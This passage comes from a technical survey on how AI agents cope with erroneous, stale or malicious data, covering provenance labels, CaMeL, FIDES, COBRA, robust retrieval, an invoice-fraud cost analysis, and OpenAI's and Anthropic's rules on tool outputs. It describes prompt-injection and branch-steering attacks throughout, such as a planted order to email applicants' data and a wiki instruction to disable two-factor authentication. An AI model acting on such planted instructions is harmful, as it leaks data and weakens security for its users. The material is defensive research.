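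The survey distinguishes between data that influenced an action and data that supports it. For example, a false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. Software can log which files an agent opened, but even detailed logs don't show whether a file changed the agent's decision. To find that out, someone has to rerun the step without the file or track the flow of information. An agent's own citations are the weakest evidence of influence, because a model can cite a page it didn't use.

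*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels spread. In the simplest scheme, each item is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several items is untrusted if one of them is. A finer label lists everyone who could have written the item. If Ann and Ben can edit one file, and Ben and Carl can edit another, a summary of both gets the label "Ann, Ben, Carl". Since nobody can say exactly which words in its prompt a language model used, its output gets the labels of everything in the prompt. One untrusted email can therefore make all the agent's later outputs untrusted. Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy, such as a rule that only trusted data may lead to a payment.

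These labels describe who could have written something, so a clerk's typing error and the same clerk's fraud get the same label.

### Withdrawing one bad item

Suppose an agent copied a wrong account number from the portal into its notes, used the notes in a monthly report and prepared three payments. When someone discovers the error, a program can follow the links from the portal entry and withdraw the note, the affected line of the report and any payment that hasn't gone out. This works whether the number was mistyped, old or planted.

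The cause still affects how much data to withdraw. If someone mistyped a number, withdrawing that number can be enough. If someone stole a login, the withdrawal should cover everything entered through it since the theft. An out-of-date record is a reason to recheck others of the same age.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tested this kind of repair on 150 cases with faults such as poisoned, stale or wrongly attributed memories. The system traced what depended on each faulty memory, kept anything with independent trusted support, and reran only the affected steps that mattered for the answer. It recovered in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair, and it kept every harmless memory. But faults came back in 26.6% of cases, more often than with the language model. The system started with a diagnosis of which memories were faulty, so the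 test doesn't measure the ability to find them.

Planted memories are hard to identify from their content. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 of them, scored so that doing nothing and deleting everything both get 0. Content detectors scored 0.036 because they check for injected commands and leaked secrets, and the planted entries were plausible false facts. Provenance records helped recovery most in that test.

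Withdrawing data removes more memories when provenance records are coarse. In an experiment described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a model turned long conversations into memories, and the researchers then deleted 1% of the conversational turns along with every memory derived from them. This erased 73.0% of the memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The smaller figure is close to the 3.9% probability (1 − 0.99⁴) that a group of four turns includes a deleted one by chance.

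Provenance links can also be wrong. *MemShift* (2026) warns that a list of what an agent read when it wrote a memory is not a reliable record of what the memory depends on. Most agents also can't undo changes yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory included a way to do so.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, limits the effects of bad data before anyone has identified it as bad. It builds on Willison's design, which uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the data that tools return, and it writes a short program that lists the tool calls. The reading model handles the untrusted data but can't call tools.

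If a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting to be emailed to Priya, the program might find the notes, have the reading model summarise them, look up Priya's address and send the email. An instruction in the notes to forward other files has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding them.

The notes could still contain a false address for Priya. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks these labels at every tool call. A policy could require recipients' addresses to come from the user's contacts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can block.

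Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how CaMeL affects task completion on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle tool outputs it has never seen. The researchers set no policies on where data could go, so the fixed plan alone caused the loss, and strict policies could reduce completion further.

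Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that provenance can get lost between agents. In one test, with every agent running CaMeL, an agent copied text from a database of job applicants into its instructions for a second agent. The second agent treated those instructions as its user's, including a planted order to email the applicants' details to an outsider. On another benchmark, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. It fell to zero when the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions and keep the data's labels. On the professional tasks, the separate channel lowered completion by another 3.2 percentage points.

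### Checking labels before each action

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, chooses its steps one at a time instead of planning them all in advance. It replaces untrusted data with a variable name, so the planning model can pass an email on without reading it. If the next step depends on the hidden text, a second model can read the text and return an answer limited to yes or no, so the untrusted text can influence the plan by only one bit of information.

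The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks. The tested version of FIDES did not restrict answers to yes or no.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

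Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without checks and none against either agent with them. Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks, but FIDES's completion rate was still 34 percentage points below the unprotected agent's. A better model reduces this loss. With o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

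Some of the loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocks payments once the agent has read the file. An agent that pays invoices would have the same problem every day, since it has to take amounts and account numbers from documents that other people wrote. The company could exempt the supplier's portal from the rule, but then a number entered with a stolen login would count as trusted too. Qu and colleagues also point out that someone has to write a policy for each new tool.

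### The cheapest seller

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a printer from the cheapest of three approved sellers, for no more than £200. The agent plans to read the three prices, choose the lowest and place the order. The sellers list £180, £170 and £120, but the third adds £75 at checkout. The agent follows its plan, pays £195 to an approved seller and stays within the limit, but the user has paid £25 more than necessary.

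Nothing on the seller's page was an instruction, and the price came from the source named in the plan. The £120 could be a typing error, last month's offer or a lure, and the agent would do the same in each case. The permission limits did contain the damage, because the agent couldn't spend more than £200 or pay a stranger. Restricting the reading model to yes-or-no answers wouldn't help, because a single false yes to "Is the third seller the cheapest?" would still decide who gets the order.

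Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe a related attack they call branch steering. An agent that operates a computer screen needs a plan with many branches ("if a cookie notice appears, close it"), and an attacker can use false data to send it down a branch they choose. The researchers tried checking what the reading model saw against the page's underlying code, or against a second model's reading of the screen. Because both checks examine a page the attacker has partly written, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can defeat the check against the code, and altered pixels can defeat the second model.

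Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan. Their system, COBRA, also decides in advance which websites, tools and values each branch may use. It stopped every attack in their benchmark, and its success rate on the harmless versions was 97% of the fixed-plan agent's. The loss in performance was larger on a general test of computer use, where Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% with COBRA, with up to five attempts at each.

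COBRA also has trouble with false prices. Zingrillo and colleagues explain that some shops' checkout requests contain only the item's identifier. COBRA then has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review can display a false one. COBRA can require the price to be a number, but a false price can meet that requirement.

### What each measure does

| Measure | Erroneous data | Stale data | Malicious data |
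|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Detects damage after signing; misses earlier mistakes | Misses it; the signature stays valid | Detects forgery and tampering; misses lies from the issuer or a stolen key |
| Timestamp | Misses it | Detects old records; misses old facts in new records | Can expose reused old data; misses new lies |
| Format check | Detects many typing errors | Misses it | Misses careful forgeries |
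| Independent second source | Usually detects it | Detects it if the second source is more current | Detects it unless the attacker controls both |
| Provenance label | Doesn't detect it; helps withdraw it later | Same, and can show its age | Can keep it out of risky actions; helps withdraw it later |
| Permission limit | Contains the damage | Contains the damage | Contains the damage and blocks forbidden actions; misses lies within the limits |

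Of these measures, only an independent second source can detect all three kinds of bad data, because it provides new evidence about the fact. Such a source is often unavailable, but provenance records can show when two apparently separate sources copied from a third.

### When provenance is missing

Most web pages, emails and database records that an agent reads have no signature and no record of who handled them. Even agents' own logs have little protection. Wang and colleagues compared observability and provenance systems and found no description of signed or tamper-evident records in any of them.

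A missing signature is stronger evidence of an attack when honest data is rarely unsigned. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is hostile, and 99% of hostile items and 90% of honest ones have no signature. A missing signature then raises the probability of an attack only from 0.10% to 0.11%. If just 2% of honest items were unsigned, it would raise the probability to 4.7%. When 90% of honest items are unsigned, a valid signature is much better evidence than a missing one, since it lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.01%.

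Under the same assumption, an agent that rejected all unsigned data would reject 99 of the 100 hostile items in a set of 100,000, but also 89,910 of the 99,900 honest ones. Its d′ would be about 1.0 and its c about 1.8, so its rejections would mostly reflect a general reluctance to accept data rather than an ability to tell hostile items from honest ones.

The relevant rate is how often the particular source signs its messages. If a supplier has signed its last 200 messages and the next one is unsigned, something has changed. The supplier's software may have failed, or somebody who couldn't forge the signature may have left it out. An agent that ignored the change would get little protection from signatures, because an attacker could simply omit them. Email has a partial remedy called DMARC, which lets a domain owner publish a rule for handling messages that fail authentication, so receivers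 know that genuine mail from that domain should pass.

Sometimes the agent itself loses the provenance record, for example by summarising a long conversation. A record missing for this reason is not evidence of an attack, though its absence still makes non-malicious faults harder to find.

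## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

An agent that has two account numbers for one supplier, and no proof of which is right, still has to decide whether to pay and which account to use. This decision depends on how likely each number is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do, so the agent can often make it without knowing why the numbers differ. It does need to know why to decide what to do next, because an old record, a typing error and a fraud call for different responses.

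### Is a phone call worth it?

After the portal's number passed the checksum, there was a 4.2% chance that a fraudster had planted it. Suppose the invoice is for $50,000, money sent to a fraudster is lost for good, and a call to the supplier costs $20 of somebody's time. The expected loss from fraud is its probability times the amount lost, 0.0416 × $50,000, or about $2,080, so the call is worth making. On a $30 invoice the expected loss is $1.25, so the call would cost more than it saves.

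In general, a check is worth making if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability that the data is false, L is the loss from acting on false data, r is the chance that the check would reveal the problem, and C is what the check costs. The figures above assume that the call always reveals a fraud, so r is 1.

The fraud prior was a guess, but for these two invoices the guess hardly matters:

| Fraud prior | Probability of fraud | Expected loss on $50,000 | Expected loss on $30 | Invoice for which a $20 call breaks even |
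|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4% | $216 | $0.13 | $4,630 |
| 0.001 | 4.2% | $2,079 | $1.25 | $481 |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | $15,128 | $9.08 | $66 |

Across this hundredfold range, the call is always worth making for the large invoice and never for the small one. The agent needs a better estimate of the fraud rate only for invoices between about $66 and $4,630.

The agent could also pay into the account in the ledger. Suppose the bank returns any payment to a closed or non-existent account, and each returned payment costs $50 in fees and delay. The ledger's account is closed if the supplier has really changed banks, which has a probability of 83.2%. The portal's account is closed or non-existent if the portal holds an old record or a typing error, which together have a probability of 12.7%. The expected costs are:

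| Choice | $50,000 invoice | $30 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the portal's number | $2,085 | $8 |
| Pay the ledger's number | $42 | $42 |
| Call first | $20 | $20 |

The ledger's number is probably wrong, but for the large invoice it is far safer than the portal's because the company would get its money back if the number were wrong. The causes matter here only because they lead to different losses. If every wrong payment were lost, whatever the cause, the agent could just add up the probabilities of all the ways the portal could be wrong (16.8%).

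A $30 invoice can put more than $30 at risk. If the agent pays it and then copies the portal's account number into the ledger, the two records will match next month, and a $50,000 invoice will go to the same account without any warning. An agent that skips the call should leave the ledger unchanged. Fraudsters may also learn the threshold and keep their invoices below it, so a company might want to check some small payments at random.

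### Checking through another channel

The call has to go to a phone number the company had on file before the account number changed. A fraudster who can edit the bank details on the portal can probably edit the phone number there too, and would confirm the false account. A call to that number would get the same answer whether or not the account was genuine, so r would be zero. It could do harm if the agent then recorded the account as verified. Replying to the email that announced the change has the same weakness.

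Suppose the supplier, reached on the old number, confirms a genuine new account 98% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 1% of the time, perhaps because a busy clerk says yes without checking. A confirmation then lowers the probability of fraud from 4.2% to about 0.05%. The remaining expected loss on $50,000 is about $25, so a second call would barely pay for itself. Asking the clerk to read out the account number, instead of reading it to them, would make a careless confirmation less likely.

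For other kinds of data, the agent needs a source that didn't get its information from the one in doubt. A manufacturer's price list can confirm a price on a reseller's website, but a comparison site that copies the reseller's prices can't. Several pages by one author likewise count as one source. An instruction to look for such a check can help agents. In Yang and colleagues' tests, VERIFY made agents adopt wrong code results less often without making them worse at using correct ones.

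### Once the cause is clearer

If the supplier recognises the portal's number as an account it closed years ago, the data is stale. The agent should get the current number and ask the supplier to update the portal. If two digits are swapped, the agent should have someone correct the record at its source so the next person or program to read it doesn't repeat the mistake.

After an attack, the agent should stop relying on anything from the portal until someone has secured it, hold any payments that depend on it, and alert the people responsible for security. It should not send the alert through the portal, where the fraudster might read it.

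If the supplier says the number was never theirs, fraud is about 95% likely on the earlier figures, because the checksum has already ruled out nearly all typing errors. That is enough to hold payments and raise an alarm.

Before the call, though, the evidence is much too weak for an accusation. If an agent reported fraud every time a mismatched account number passed the checksum, it would be wrong about 23 times out of 24. It would delay honest suppliers' payments and put clerks under suspicion, and the security staff would soon learn to ignore its reports. A neutral question, such as "We have two account numbers for you. Which should we use?", is suitable whatever the cause.

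Even when fraud is likely, the agent can report what changed and when, and let people decide who is to blame. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, rules out models enforcing the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. An agent that followed this rule would tell its user about the suspected fraud, and the user would decide whether to go to the police.

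### When an independent check isn't available

When no independent source exists, or finding one would take too long, the agent may still be able to take a step that it can reverse. It could prepare the $50,000 payment and schedule it for tomorrow, which leaves time for someone to answer the phone. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model should suggest archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. OpenAI also recommends backups and trial runs before steps that can't be reversed. A $1 test payment helps only if the supplier, reached through a trusted channel, says whether the dollar arrived, because a fraudster's account would accept it too.

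Asking the user makes sense when the user may know something the agent doesn't, for example that the supplier announced a new bank at last week's meeting. It also makes sense when the choice depends on how much risk the user will accept. Asking is much less useful if the user will just look at the same portal the agent did.

Asking too many questions can make the answers worthless. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions may get them used to approving everything, in which case r falls toward zero but each question still costs C. On the earlier figures, about 24 of every 1,000 invoices would have a mismatch that passes the checksum. At $20 per question, asking about those 24 would cost $480, while asking about all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and catch no more frauds of this kind, since a planted number always differs from the ledger.

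The agent can also proceed and disclose the conflict. This suits a research question, where the user reads the answer before relying on it. If two pages name different chancellors, the agent can say which name it used, give the dates of both pages and explain its choice. Disclosure can't reverse a payment that has already gone out. It also doesn't replace good judgement, since Yang and colleagues' DISCLOSE instruction only slightly reduced how often agents adopted wrong outputs.

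How well setting the data aside works depends on what the agent can use instead. For the large invoice, the ledger was a good fallback because the bank would return a mistaken payment. An agent that rejects the only report of today's exchange rate has no comparable fallback.

An agent should stop when a mistake would be serious and permanent and none of the other responses would reduce the risk enough. If an agent can't tell whether a database holds the only copy of a company's records, it shouldn't delete the database. But stopping has drawbacks too, and an attacker may want the agent to stop. If the agent freezes a supplier's payments whenever two records disagree, anyone who can edit one of the records can keep that supplier from being paid.

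### Combining sources that disagree

An agent with several sources has to decide how much weight to give each one. For a yes-or-no question with independent sources and no reason to favour either answer beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a source that is right with probability s a weight of ln[s/(1 − s)]. A source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If three of the weaker sources contradict the better one, their combined weight is 2.54, so the agent should still believe the better source, which has a 60% chance of being right. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a similar idea in RAGRank, a 2025 method that takes a source's authority into account when ranking documents. But an attacker who takes over a highly trusted source also gets the weight given to that source.

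Another approach limits how much damage any one source can do. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so a single hostile one can determine the answer. Their method, RobustRAG, works in three steps:

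1. It divides the passages into separate groups of one or more.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone.
3. A program combines the answers in a way that limits the effect of each one.

In one version, a program counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the passages. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and each of ten passages forms its own group. Seven answers contain "Everest", two contain nothing useful, and one, from a hostile passage, contains "Fuji", so the program drops "Fuji". A passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times still adds only one to its count.

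The other version works one token at a time. The model calculates next-token probabilities separately for each group, and the program combines them. No probability can exceed 1, so if the program averages ten groups, one hostile passage can shift a token's average by at most 0.1.

These limits allow Xiang and colleagues to prove a guarantee for some questions. If a is the correct answer and M(r′, a) is the score of a response r′, the method has robustness τ when

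M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response that an attacker could cause with k′ hostile passages. The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything in those passages and put them anywhere in the search results. In a test that scores answers as 0 or 1, a τ of 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Under attack, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly and might well answer more, while ordinary RAG had no guarantee for any question. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

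The guarantee holds only if passages that are honest and useful outnumber the hostile ones. Honest but irrelevant passages don't count, so if only two passages in ten contain the answer, two hostile ones can be enough to defeat the method. Most of the tests had only one hostile passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of hostile passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That is less reassuring for an obscure question, because only a few pages may cover it.

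RobustRAG also counts passages regardless of who wrote them or when. Three copies of an old press release get three votes, while a single page with the current answer gets one. Because the model reads each group separately, it may never see the conflict or compare the dates. Xiang and colleagues ignore timestamps because attackers can forge them, which is reasonable against attackers but a drawback when the problem is stale data. Larger groups let the model compare more passages, but a malicious passage then corrupts a larger share of the answers. With ten passages in groups of two, it corrupts one answer in five, compared with one in ten when the model reads each passage alone.

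Later methods still depend on similar conditions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) has the model read several overlapping samples of the passages and combines their internal representations. Its standard test has one poisoned passage among eight. A system must reach a minimum accuracy to count as robust, so it can't qualify by refusing every question. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose representations are outliers. Its guarantee requires an honest majority, and it assumes the attacker can't access the model that produces the representations.

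*RAGSentinel* treats a passage as suspicious if it stands apart from the others. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead looks for groups of passages whose structure suggests coordination. Both patterns can have innocent causes. A page with this morning's news may be an outlier among older articles, and three honest reports of the same event may look coordinated. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that it can wrongly remove honest documents that agree closely, and that a few poisoned documents may form a pattern too weak to detect. It leaves how to distinguish coordination from honest agreement to future work.

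None of these methods settles the invoice case, which has only two records. A vote between the portal and the ledger would end in a tie, so the agent needs new evidence.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should treat tool outputs. The 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that the context can override. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instruction in them unless somebody with authority has told it to follow that instruction. OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

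A user can give a web page authority without knowing that someone has tampered with it. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, and an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this is an odd request from an IT department, and ask before doing it. More generally, if the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should lean toward asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences.

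Rules about instructions don't help with a false account number, but the current *Model Spec* also has an example close to the invoice case. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade-press article, the agent in the example pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The calculation above supports asking for a $50,000 invoice. For a $30 invoice, asking is worthwhile only if it also protects later payments to the same account.

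Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants for its Claude models, tells Claude to treat instructions in tool outputs, documents and search results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on the user's wishes. This is close to OpenAI's rule.

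Under the constitution, Claude can also reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be more sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. This is a sensible starting point, since established tools are usually right. But the agent has to notice the evidence of a fault and act on it, which many agents failed to do when Yang and colleagues gave them a broken code executor. A long-standing supplier's portal also still looks like an established source after a fraudster has stolen the login.

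Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a probability of fraud or an amount of money at which an agent should stop and ask. They leave the model to judge what counts as clear evidence, an unreliable website or a costly action. Anthropic does this on purpose, because in most cases it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules it might need. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, but *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Changed bank details on a large invoice are a fairly easy case, but a $400 invoice is harder when it is due today and the supplier isn't answering the phone.

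A company that uses an agent can settle some of these questions in advance. OpenAI recommends agreeing on a written scope for each task, including a maximum cost and the points at which the agent must stop for approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that let users set their own rules and that undergo a separate check before they act. For invoices, a company could require a call to a number on file before the first large payment to any new account, and forbid changes to the ledger until someone has confirmed the number. Building this rule into the program that sends the payments would be safer than relying on the model to follow it, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.
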